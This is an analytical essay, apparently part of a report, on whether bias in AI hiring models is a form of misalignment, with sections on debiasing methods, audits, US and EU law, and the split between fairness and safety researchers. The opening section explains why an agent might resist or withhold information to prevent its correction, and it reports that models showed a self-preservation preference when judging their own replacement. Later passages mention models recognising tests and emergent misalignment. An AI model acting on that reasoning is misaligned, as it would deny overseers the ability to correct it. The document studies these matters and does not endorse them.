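Biased models differ most clearly from the systems feared in catastrophic scenarios in how they respond to correction. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms, a biased screening model is only weakly strategic. Its reward differs from what people value, but unlike a strongly strategic system, it cannot manipulate people or rewrite that reward.

Suppose a robot earns one point per box and moves 100 boxes a day. Its owners want to retrain it to slow down near vases, after which it would move 80. Measured by the original reward, the correction costs 20 points a day. More generally, let R be the current objective, π the behavior that does best by it, and π′ the behavior after a correction. Then

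V_R(π) ≥ V_R(π′)

where V_R is the total reward counted by R. The inequality holds because nothing scores higher on R than π does. An agent that plans far enough ahead, and can affect whether the correction happens, would therefore score at least as well by preventing it, provided that doing so costs little. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such a system might withhold information from people who are about to rewrite its reward.

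The inequality also applies to a screening model, since retraining it on better labels would lower its score on the old labels. But the model only answers yes or no about an applicant, which does not affect whether anyone retrains it, and its training scored each decision separately. Giving the model long tasks and control over other software might change this, but making its predictions more accurate would not.

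Language models' judgments show something like a preference for staying in place. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models judged whether one AI system should replace another, and their judgments differed sharply depending on whether the prompt cast them as the current system or the proposed replacement. Some models recognized the situation as a possible test, so the experiments may understate the effect. The effect resembles the hiring bias, since a label that should not matter changes the verdict. It is weak evidence that models would resist replacement, though, because people also tend to defend their jobs and a model could have learned the pattern from their writing. A recommendation against replacement is also much easier to override than an agent that disables its off switch.

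Errors can also persist in a system that does nothing to prevent their correction. A police department that noticed a feedback loop in its patrols, for example, could correct it without the software interfering.

### Ordinary software faults

Some discriminatory failures are not misalignment in any useful sense. A program for reading résumés might delete every accented letter, so that an employer's database cannot match many Hispanic applicants to their references. Such a program doesn't do what its programmers intended, and they can fix it without reconsidering what the employer wants. The health-care algorithm, by contrast, did exactly what its developers had specified. A model that misjudges résumés in Portuguese because it hardly knows the language lacks an ability, and nothing suggests that it has learned the wrong goal.

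Engineers can look for most biases in AI systems much as they look for software faults, by testing many combinations of circumstances and correcting what they find. When they eventually stop finding new problems in ordinary software, either few faults remain or the tests are missing them. A strongly strategic system might also be recognizing the tests and adjusting its behavior. Removing the ordinary biases first would make this strategic behavior easier to investigate, because fewer other explanations would remain for anything odd the system did. People worried about catastrophe therefore have a practical reason to study bias, even if the two have different causes.

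### Whose intentions count

If misalignment means doing what the designer did not want, a bias that the designer wanted or tolerated is not misalignment, however unjust it is. In the hiring experiments, current models mostly favored women and Black applicants. Under this definition, that bias is misalignment only if the designers neither wanted nor tolerated it.

Arguably, such a bias suits the developers. A company whose model disadvantaged Black applicants would face a scandal, and a slight bias in their favor makes that less likely. Reasoning that never mentions race also avoids controversy. If this explains the models' behavior, it did not go against their developers' wishes, and the experiments are a poor analogy for a system that misbehaves despite serious efforts to prevent it.

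One reply is that developers probably expected their models to absorb a bias against women and minorities from human writing, and pushed too hard in the other direction. Overcorrecting still means missing their target, and it shows how imprecise their methods are. Another reply is that US law forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex in either direction, so a model with this bias exposes its developer's customers to lawsuits. The bias may also have come from the views of the people whose writing the models learned to imitate, without anyone choosing it. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which account is right, but developers could help by publishing the targets they set in post-training and the gaps they measured before release.

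LaCroix does not make the designer the only judge of whether a system is aligned. He separates three sources of misalignment: a poor objective, people's inability to see what a system is doing, and conflict among the people whose interests are at stake. Fixing one does not necessarily fix the others. He would ask whether any given system is "aligned enough", for whom, and with what trade-offs.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, turn the "for whom" into a number. They count people and AI systems as members of one population and ask how likely two randomly chosen members are to have conflicting goals. If every member has one goal, and any two different goals conflict, the probability is

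1 − Σᵢ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of the population with goal i. Suppose four managers want to hire people who resemble their current staff, and their model selects for the same thing. In this population of five, misalignment is zero. Adding five applicants who want the employer to judge them on ability alone raises it to 0.5. Adding ten more managers who agree with the first four lowers it to 0.375, although the applicants are no better off. The number describes disagreement, so it cannot say who is right.

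Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, argues that "alignment" covers at least six problems, including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible, getting systems to solve problems as specified, and ensuring good long-term results for society. Grietzer also argues that people who treat one of these as central rely on an unstated theory of how it relates to the rest. The strong claim depends on such a theory. Evidence about hiring models bears directly on whether AI reasoning is intelligible and whether systems do what their users specify, but it bears on takeover only if the problems share causes.

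LaCroix gives a different reason to expect trouble as systems grow. As a system becomes more general, is used more widely and affects more varied people, it becomes harder to see what it is doing and to satisfy everyone. He presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem. It would make a biased model an early example of large social harm, but not of an agent escaping control.

### One model judged by four standards

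The verdict on the models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) depends on the standard used to judge them. On average, the post-trained models selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black applicants 8 percent more often than white ones. They selected disabled applicants 6 percent less often than others. The researchers compared ten models before and after post-training and found that it had increased the advantages for women and Black applicants about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled applicants.

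A designer who wanted equal treatment would object to all three results, while one who wanted to help groups that employers have excluded would object only to the third. The disability penalty is the hardest to explain as something a developer wanted, and evidence from the one family of models with fully open training data suggests an oversight. Its safety training data contained 34 percent fewer texts advocating equality for disabled people than texts advocating gender equality, and 40 percent fewer than texts advocating racial equality.

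The user is an employer who wants the most capable staff, so the models make an error when they treat identical applicants differently. Post-training still helped this employer overall, because the models barely responded to qualifications before it.

Applicants would disagree about the model because it helps a Black woman without a disability but puts a disabled white man at a disadvantage for his race, gender and disability. If these three effects multiply, which is consistent with the researchers' tests of each pair, he is selected about 77 percent as often as she is.

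Whether these choices are legal depends on which rule applies. Choosing between identical applicants because of race or sex is disparate treatment, so a rejected man might have a claim as well as a rejected disabled applicant. Disability law can also require an employer to make reasonable accommodations, so ignoring disability might not be enough. Yet the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to look for adverse impact, would flag none of the three gaps. Men are selected at 88 percent of the women's rate, white applicants at 93 percent of the Black applicants' rate, and disabled applicants at 94 percent of the rate for others. The ratio for the three traits combined is 77 percent, which falls below the threshold, but an audit that checked one trait at a time would miss it.

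### Whether remedies carry over

The strong claim would gain support if a remedy for discrimination also reduced other misaligned behavior. But a remedy for one bias does not always work even for other biases. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three open models to prefer unbiased answers to questions about gender. Overall accuracy then improved for most of the other groups tested, including those defined by age or religion. But on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, all three models did significantly worse on physical appearance. Results for sexual orientation and disability also declined.

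The closest thing to a shared remedy comes from Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They start from the idea that an incidental trait shared by all the training examples, such as a malicious tone, pushes the model's parameters the same way every time. The task itself is more varied and pushes them in many directions. The researchers fine-tune a model normally, find the strongest single pattern in how each grid of parameters changed, and discard the model. They then fine-tune a fresh copy, removing that pattern from each update g:

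g′ = g − ⟨g, P⟩ P

Here P is the pattern scaled to length 1, and ⟨g, P⟩ measures how much of the pattern the update contains. The method does not require anyone to name the unwanted trait beforehand.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted result | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
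| Right-leaning financial posts from Reddit | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |

Before any fine-tuning, the figure in the last row was 33.6 percent, so the method removed a little over half of the political drift. The same procedure worked on both emergent misalignment and a bias, as we would expect if the strong claim were true. However, the researchers found a new pattern for each dataset, so only the technique transferred, not a particular repair. Political slant is also not discrimination, and the method can only prevent a model from learning a bias during fine-tuning, not remove an existing one.

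### The search for a shared cause

A shared mechanism inside the models would be stronger evidence. Studies of emergent misalignment have found some overlap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that harmful training in four unrelated subjects draws on a common set of internal directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Of the five heads that contributed most to misalignment in each fine-tuned model, three were in the same positions in every model.

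The evidence on bias is weaker. Bakman and colleagues produced failures on gender equality, privacy and physical safety with the same kind of fine-tuning, but this does not show that the failures share a mechanism inside the model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how hints in the prompt sway models' answers, for instance toward agreeing with the user. Correcting one such bias inside the model partly reduced others, but each correction worked best on the bias it was derived from.

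There is good evidence that bias and other misaligned behavior can arise from the same kind of training error, but little evidence so far that they share mechanisms inside the model. Researchers could test for shared mechanisms more directly with existing tools. They could remove the persona directions from a screening model and see whether the racial gap in interviews shrinks, or apply Karvonen and Marks's correction for race and gender and see whether the model also stops favoring its own company's answers.

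## What each view implies for methods

An employer with a biased hiring model can choose a remedy without knowing whether bias and catastrophic misalignment share a cause. For example, a delivery company might receive 2,000 applications a year for dispatcher jobs, half of them from women. Its recruiters used to interview 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women, who were equally qualified. The company fine-tunes an open language model on those decisions, and the model now recommends 300 men and 200 women for interviews.

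On the alignment view, the company's mistake was training the model to imitate its recruiters. On the data view, the problem was the prejudice in the records, and on the deployment view, it was the decision to let a score determine who gets an interview.

### Choosing a better outcome to predict

The alignment view suggests starting with the label. The company would write down what it wants from a dispatcher, such as few missed deliveries, and check whether men and women with the same score do equally well by that measure. If the women miss fewer deliveries, the label understates their ability, much as the cost label understated Black patients' needs. The company could then train the model to predict missed deliveries instead.

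This is harder in hiring than in health care because the company knows only how the people it hired performed. If its recruiters held women to a stricter standard, the women in the records would outperform the men, and the model might wrongly learn that women make better dispatchers. The company could hire some applicants at random from those near the cutoff and track their work, but that takes time, and some of those hired would do the job badly. The new measure could also be unfair, for instance if managers gave women the busiest shifts.

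An off-the-shelf language model may have no hiring label to replace. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) points out that traditional hiring algorithms learn from human ratings of past applicants, whereas a language model can rate applicants from general instructions alone. The company then sets its target in the prompt. "Find people who fit our team" sets a different target from "find people who can direct forty vans at once", and the model may not follow either one closely.

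A better label could also matter in court. Xiang and Raji (2019) explain in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that showing unequal outcomes is only the first step in a US disparate impact case. The employer can then defend its method as serving a legitimate business goal, but it can still lose if the applicant shows that a less discriminatory method would have served that goal. A model trained on missed deliveries might be such a method.

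### Reweighting and rewriting the records

The data view implies that developers should correct the records. Suppose the records cover 9,000 men and 1,000 women. Rebalancing gives each woman's record nine times the weight, so that both groups count equally in training. This helps if the model misjudges women because it has seen too few of them. But the recruiters interviewed 200 of the 1,000 women, and rebalancing leaves that rate at 20 percent. With more weight on those records, the model would learn the recruiters' prejudice more precisely.

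The company could instead give extra weight only to the women whom recruiters interviewed. A weight of 1.71 raises the women's rate to 30 percent, because 342 is about 30 percent of 342 + 800. But the company is then deciding what its recruiters should have done, so it has in effect chosen a new target.

Another remedy is counterfactual augmentation. For each record, the company adds a copy that changes the applicant's gender and keeps the recruiter's decision. The training data then contains every set of qualifications equally often for men and women, with the same decisions, so gender no longer helps the model predict them. If the men and women had similar qualifications, the model would learn an interview rate of 29 percent for both, the average over the original 10,000 people. The copies have to change every sign of gender, though, because if they change the name but keep a women's college,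 the model can still use the college to predict the decision.

A company that cannot retrain its model might rewrite each new application instead. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2025) shows why this can fail for individuals. Suppose the company has a language model rewrite Maria's résumé with a randomly chosen gender, then scores the result. The rewrite must fill in details her résumé leaves out, such as which sports a man with her background would have played, and these details may affect the score. If every rewritten résumé has a 50 percent chance of passing, men and women pass equally often. But if Maria and an otherwise identical man each get a separate rewrite, there is a 50 percent chance that one passes and the other fails. In theory, augmentation during training avoids this problem, because with unlimited data the model is trained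 on every possible version and learns to ignore the differences.

Cotta and Maddison propose a more flexible standard. Let Ŷ(z) be the decision the applicant would get if their gender were z, and let S be information that the comparison holds fixed, such as years of experience. The standard requires

P(Ŷ(woman) = yes | S = s) = P(Ŷ(man) = yes | S = s)

for every value s. If S contains nothing, the standard compares only whole populations. The more S contains, the closer the standard comes to equal treatment of each individual. Someone still has to choose S, and under certain causal assumptions this choice repeats the dispute over COMPAS. An empty S leads to equal selection rates, while using the true outcome as S leads to equalized odds, ProPublica's standard.

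Cotta and Maddison approximate the standard by prompting a language model to remove the signs of gender from a text, add a randomly chosen gender and make a decision. They repeat this several times and take the majority answer. Across six datasets, this reduced bias more consistently than telling the models to be fair. The method assumes that a model can write what a résumé would have contained if the applicant had been of another gender. Cotta and Maddison call this their strongest assumption, since training text rarely includes both versions of the same life.

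### Finding and removing race inside the model

The delivery company has its model's parameters, so it could also edit the model's internal activity. This remedy fits the alignment view because it corrects what the model learned without changing the records.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried it on two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote short profiles of university and job applicants in which only the name suggested race. To find where a model represents race, they swapped parts of its activity between applicants. Take two applicants, Connor and Lakesha, with different qualifications. The researchers run both profiles through the model and record its representations at the end of the prompt, H(Connor) and H(Lakesha). They then combine the two:

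H′ = P⊥ H(Connor) + P H(Lakesha)

Here P keeps the part of a representation that lies along a chosen set of directions, called a subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. If the subspace contains only race, the model should now decide as it would for someone with Connor's qualifications and Lakesha's name. The researchers can check this by running the model on that profile. An algorithm adjusts the subspace until the two decisions match as often as possible. In Gemma, they matched up to 85 percent of the time, with a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048.

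To reduce the bias, the researchers replaced the part of each applicant's representation that lies in the subspace with an average over all races. They measured bias by giving each profile names from four racial groups. Their score is 0 if the decision never changes and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. The table shows the results of finding the subspace in Gemma's university admissions decisions and using it elsewhere.

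| Where they used the subspace | Bias score before | Bias score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55% | 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

The subspace found for admissions also worked for hiring. It did not carry over to a bulleted list, where the bias score fell only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole representation worked about as well, so finding the subspace added little. The hiring result is modest evidence, because removing 500 random dimensions also lowered the score, to 4.0. Results for Llama were weaker.

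Karvonen and Marks's edit did carry over from invented scenarios to realistic résumés, perhaps because they applied it to every layer and throughout the text, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the end of the prompt. The delivery company would at least have to repeat its tests whenever it changed its application form.

Instructions were even less reliable. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma not to discriminate in hiring, its bias score rose from 8.6 to 20.3. When they told it that ignoring race was "very important", it rejected every applicant. Larger models follow instructions better than these small ones from 2024, but Karvonen and Marks found that warnings also failed in commercial models.

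Editing out gender would not stop the model from penalizing a two-year career gap. Group-robust training or a few targeted examples might stop it, but only if the company already suspected the gap was a problem.

### Learning from preferences and written principles

Whether a career gap should count against an applicant is partly a question of values. Developers often teach values through preference learning, which trains a reward model on people's comparisons of two answers. A common version assumes that

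P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward for each answer. Suppose answer A penalizes career gaps, answer B ignores gaps due to illness or child care, and 90 percent of raters prefer A. The reward model will then put A ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A hiring model trained only to maximize this reward will choose A every time, so the 10 percent who prefer B have no influence on its decisions. If they are mostly mothers and disabled people, the training has turned a difference of opinion into a disadvantage for those groups.

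A company could ask different groups separately for their preferences and decide openly how to combine them. It could also show raters pairs of decisions about the same résumé under two names, which would reveal a bias that raters couldn't see in one decision alone.

Alternatively, the company could write down principles, such as "do not penalize a gap due to illness", and have another model judge answers against them during training. People can read and dispute a written principle more easily than a reward model's parameters. But the hiring model might learn to follow the principle in its explanations and not in its decisions, as current models seem to do with race. The company may also forget a group when it writes the principles, as some developers may have done with disabled people.

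Involving the people affected is one way to catch such omissions. Applicants, dispatchers and disability organizations could help choose the outcome to predict, draft the principles and decide which mistakes matter most. Supporters of the alignment view can endorse this as a way to find the right target, and supporters of the deployment view can endorse it as a way to share power. Xiang and Raji criticize machine learning researchers for reducing procedural fairness to the choice of a model's inputs. In law, procedural justice concerns how people reach and review decisions, including whether anyone can contest them, so a panel whose advice the company can ignore would not provide it.

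### Tests that change only the name

All three views require a way to check whether a remedy worked. The delivery company could start with the four-fifths rule, which its model fails because it recommends women at two-thirds of the men's rate. But applicants differ in many ways besides sex, so the ratio alone cannot show whether the model would treat a woman and an otherwise identical man differently.

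A correspondence experiment, such as Karvonen and Marks's résumé test, can detect discrimination by race or gender. Researchers submit the same application more than once, changing only details that signal race or gender, such as the name and pronouns. Since the qualifications stay the same, a consistent difference in scores must come from the details that changed.

Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications from 1 to 5, and the results were ambiguous. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants if only a 5 counted as passing, but white applicants passed more often if a 4 was enough. They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had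 eight language models rate them.

The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. In further tests of GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, added federal guidance against discrimination or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. Knowledge at Wharton describes a later version of the study with 11 models and similar results.

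Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had published a discrimination evaluation in 2023 that found disparities in the same direction. Both studies tested models that are now obsolete. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is the closest comparison for newer models and covers releases up to April 2026. On race, GPT-3.5-turbo favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with human employers. Nine of the 13 newer models favored Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. These results are encouraging but weak evidence about real hiring, because the models saw only brief job details and had to answer in one word.

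Names in correspondence experiments can also suggest a person's age, class or religion as well as race. If a model scores Lakesha and Connor differently, it may be responding partly to these other signals. Gaebler and colleagues selected the names that most strongly signaled each group in North Carolina's voter records. These names signal race clearly, but they may be unusual in other ways and may not represent most members of the group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, therefore treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for what names signal rather than facts about people. Using many names for each group helps only if the other signals vary within the group.

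A model can also pass the test and still disadvantage a group. If the delivery company deleted names and pronouns before scoring, changing them could not affect the scores. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, language models could still accurately infer race and gender, and the differences in selection rates barely changed. If changing the name closed 4 points of the company's 10-point gap, the other 6 might come from career breaks or other differences between the applications, which the experiment holds fixed.

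### Audits, appeals and the law

The deployment view focuses on the company's procedures. Before using the model, the company could write an impact assessment that describes what the score will decide, whom it could disadvantage, what alternatives exist and who can stop the system. It could then audit the results for each job separately, since the pymetrics records showed that a vendor's totals can hide gaps in particular positions. The assessment is useful only if unfavorable findings can delay the launch, and the audit is useful only if someone is required to act on its results.

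New York City's experience shows that an audit requirement can have little effect. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required independent audits of automated hiring tools, including published selection-rate ratios by race and gender. Gaebler and colleagues note that the law did not require employers to address a disparity and let them decide whether it covered them. Only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

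Colorado has moved away from assessments. In 2024 it passed an AI law that would have required them, but as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, that law never took effect. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* describes the replacement, signed in May 2026, as a shift toward disclosure and consumer rights. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the delivery company would have these duties from January 1, 2027:

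- It must tell applicants that it uses an automated system in the decision.
- Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the system played.
- If the applicant asks, it must explain how to correct inaccurate personal data, though this does not extend to predictions or scores.
- It must also offer human review on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

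The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased recommendations closely.

These rights help an applicant whose résumé lists the wrong dates. They help much less with the delivery company's gap, because an applicant who sees only her own explanation cannot tell that the model recommends fewer women. Applicants also cannot sue under the act, which the state's attorney general enforces. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October 2026, when Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses needed more time (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had said it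 would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which may exclude unintended bias.

The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Its AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their developers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, then prevent and correct them. But these rules do not apply to hiring until December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

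An audit also needs data on who the applicants are, which privacy law often restricts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets developers and organizations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions, which include showing that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough and deleting the sensitive data once the bias is corrected. The delivery company could therefore record ethnicity for an audit but could not keep the data indefinitely.

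The company could also decide not to use the model. Under the deployment view, it should reject the model if the score does not predict good work, or if applicants have no real way to challenge the score. But the company would then return to the recruiters who interviewed 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. Giving up the model would prevent it from spreading the recruiters' prejudice to other employers, but the company would still need a remedy for that prejudice, such as structured interviews or a lottery among qualified applicants.

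### Where the remedies conflict and where they agree

Suppose the company raises women's scores to make up for past discrimination. A supporter of the data view might say this corrects the record, but a correspondence experiment would show that the model now favors a woman over an otherwise identical man. Xiang and Raji trace this conflict to two purposes of antidiscrimination law: stopping decision-makers from classifying people by race or sex, and dismantling hierarchies between groups, even if that requires unequal treatment.

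In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven committed disparate treatment when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion test because no Black candidates would have advanced. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Some scholars conclude that the law may forbid correcting an algorithm's results afterward. Others read the case more narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the test. On either reading, the delivery company would be safer choosing a better label before it scores anyone than adjusting applicants' scores by gender afterward.

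The views also differ on human review. Under the deployment view, a person should be able to overrule the model. But if the company has already corrected the label, recruiters who overrule the model freely may bring back the old gap. The views differ again on whether many employers should share one well-tested model. The alignment view supports sharing because a single correction then reaches every applicant, while under the deployment view the risk is that a single mistake could shut the same people out at all of those employers.

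All three views support testing the model with paired applications before each change and comparing results for men and women in each job. They also support the costly experiment of hiring some applicants at random from those near the cutoff. Under the alignment view, this experiment would provide a better label. Under the data view, it would provide records that the recruiters' prejudice had not shaped. Under the deployment view, it would show whether people just above the cutoff do the job any better than people just below it, and so whether the company has good reason to use the score.

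## How fairness and alignment researchers work together or apart

Supporters of all three views could learn from an experiment that hired some applicants at random, but the researchers who might design it mostly belong to two groups that seldom write papers together. Two studies have measured how separate the groups are, and both compare "AI safety", which includes alignment, with "AI ethics", which includes fairness along with subjects such as privacy and surveillance. Neither study compares fairness and alignment alone.

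### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection, and calculated the share of links that stayed within one field:

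h = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE)

Among safety and ethics researchers, 83.1 percent of coauthorship links joined two people in the same field. The separate figures for each field imply that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. If people had chosen coauthors without regard to field, about 49 would have crossed.

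The method itself produces some of this separation. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, and each author by the same share across all of that author's papers. A joint paper's keywords count toward both coauthors' scores, which makes the scores more alike. Someone whose papers match only safety keywords therefore cannot have written with someone whose papers match only ethics keywords. The researchers checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling removes this effect along with any real preference for one's own field, so the check cannot distinguish this effect from a real preference.

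Keywords are also a crude guide to a paper's field. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could be classed in either field depending on which word it uses. More than half of the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) had matches from both lists, which suggests more overlap than the 83.1 percent figure does. The collection also leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

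Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. Their detailed results include a similar figure for authors, with 88.1 percent of the shortest coauthor chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers running through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. But when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 86.4 percent. A few prolific people link much of this network however its members are labeled, so the concentration is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

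By another of their measures, the two fields look less like closed camps. A chain of coauthors connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers within five steps, compared with 16.9 percent of pairs from different fields and 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. The figure for different fields was below the 21.5 percent expected if field labels were assigned at random, but it was still higher than the figure for pairs of ethics researchers.

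### How often authors discuss the other field

Researchers can use another field's ideas without coauthoring papers with anyone in it, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers. They counted papers from the two main ethics conferences as ethics. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection.

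A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first measured how directly the authors engaged with the other field's positions, and the second measured how far they brought the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The researchers named the four combinations of high and low scores. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

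| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score shows only that the paper was about something else. Someone measuring racial gaps in loan approvals has little reason to discuss agents that tamper with their rewards. The study also doesn't compare other pairs of neighboring fields, so low engagement may be normal.

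The classification is uncertain too. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first classified as something other than disengagement. Their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's explanations for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own when persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

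They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had labeled disengaged. If 2 percent of all the papers with that label were really bridges, the table would be missing 67 bridges, more than the 59 it includes. A random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 13 percent of the time. The number of bridges could therefore be twice as high as reported, though still small.

About 40 percent of safety papers mention ethics research, mostly in passing, while 25 percent of ethics papers mention safety research. Ethics authors are more than four times as likely to reject the other field's approach outright (1.48 versus 0.34 percent), and safety authors are more likely to connect the two fields (2.14 versus 1.19 percent).

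### Shared work on values and separate work on robustness

The two fields overlap most directly on questions of values. About 31 percent of the bridging papers concern moral reasoning and 25 percent concern reward models, compared with about 10 percent of disengaged papers for each topic. The bridging papers typically apply a safety method, such as a reward model, to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. The confrontational papers cover these topics at least as often, and some express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into a single target. Both groups would face this problem with the raters who disagreed about career gaps in the delivery company's hiring model.

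A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, or reliability when inputs are unusual or hostile, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. This is a missed opportunity, because group DRO, the training method that more than doubled accuracy in the hair-color model's worst group, is a robustness method that corrects an unequal error rate. Part of the gap may come from the coding, since one researcher assigned each paper at most three topics from its title and abstract and could have missed a secondary interest in robustness.

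Safeguards from the two fields can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalized groups. A hypothetical filter might block nearly all abusive messages, but also block 80 of every 1,000 harmless messages in one dialect and 20 of every 1,000 in another. It would score well on a safety test that counts only the abuse it misses. Someone would have to compare how often it blocks harmless messages in each dialect to find that the rate is four times as high in the first.

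### Whether fairness work helps or endangers alignment

Paul Christiano's 2022 worry about bland chatbots is an argument for keeping the fields distinct. He defines alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. Under that definition, the developer decides whether a chatbot should discuss sex or politics, and people can disagree with that decision without rejecting the technique. If people confuse the decision with the technique, a backlash against bland chatbots could also hurt the research meant to prevent a catastrophe.

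Stephen Casper called his response "a reply but not an objection". He agreed that the backlash could happen but gave three reasons for safety researchers to work on present problems such as discrimination. These problems matter in themselves, solving them would produce tools and laws that could help with larger dangers, and the work would win allies. For instance, discrimination cases could lead to legal definitions of harm and procedures for seeking redress, which might later stop a company from releasing a dangerous system.

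The lawsuit against Workday gives some support to the legal part of this argument, because the court has to consider how to divide responsibility between the company that makes a model and the company that uses it. The same question would arise if an AI agent damaged a customer's systems. But precedents can weaken, as when Colorado replaced its law requiring impact assessments before the law took effect.

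Casper based his case for winning allies on his own experience. He reported several conversations with people who sympathized with safety research but felt that its community dismissed their concerns, and he considered this dismissal a much greater source of backlash than bland chatbots. One reader replied that the people who build AI regard many critics of bias as "annoying scolds", and that safety researchers would have more influence if they kept their distance from these critics. Casper may have been thinking of allies in civil rights organizations, who can help pass laws, and the reader of engineers at AI companies, who can change how models are trained.

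### What each side fears from the other

Many fairness researchers object that talk of future catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from people AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They describe the result as "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until researchers have dealt with speculative dangers.

Whether fairness or alignment research displaces the other depends on who funds it. A donor who cares only about human extinction probably would not otherwise have funded an audit of hiring software, but a government institute with a fixed staff has to choose between the two. Neither study measured funding, so neither can show how much displacement occurs.

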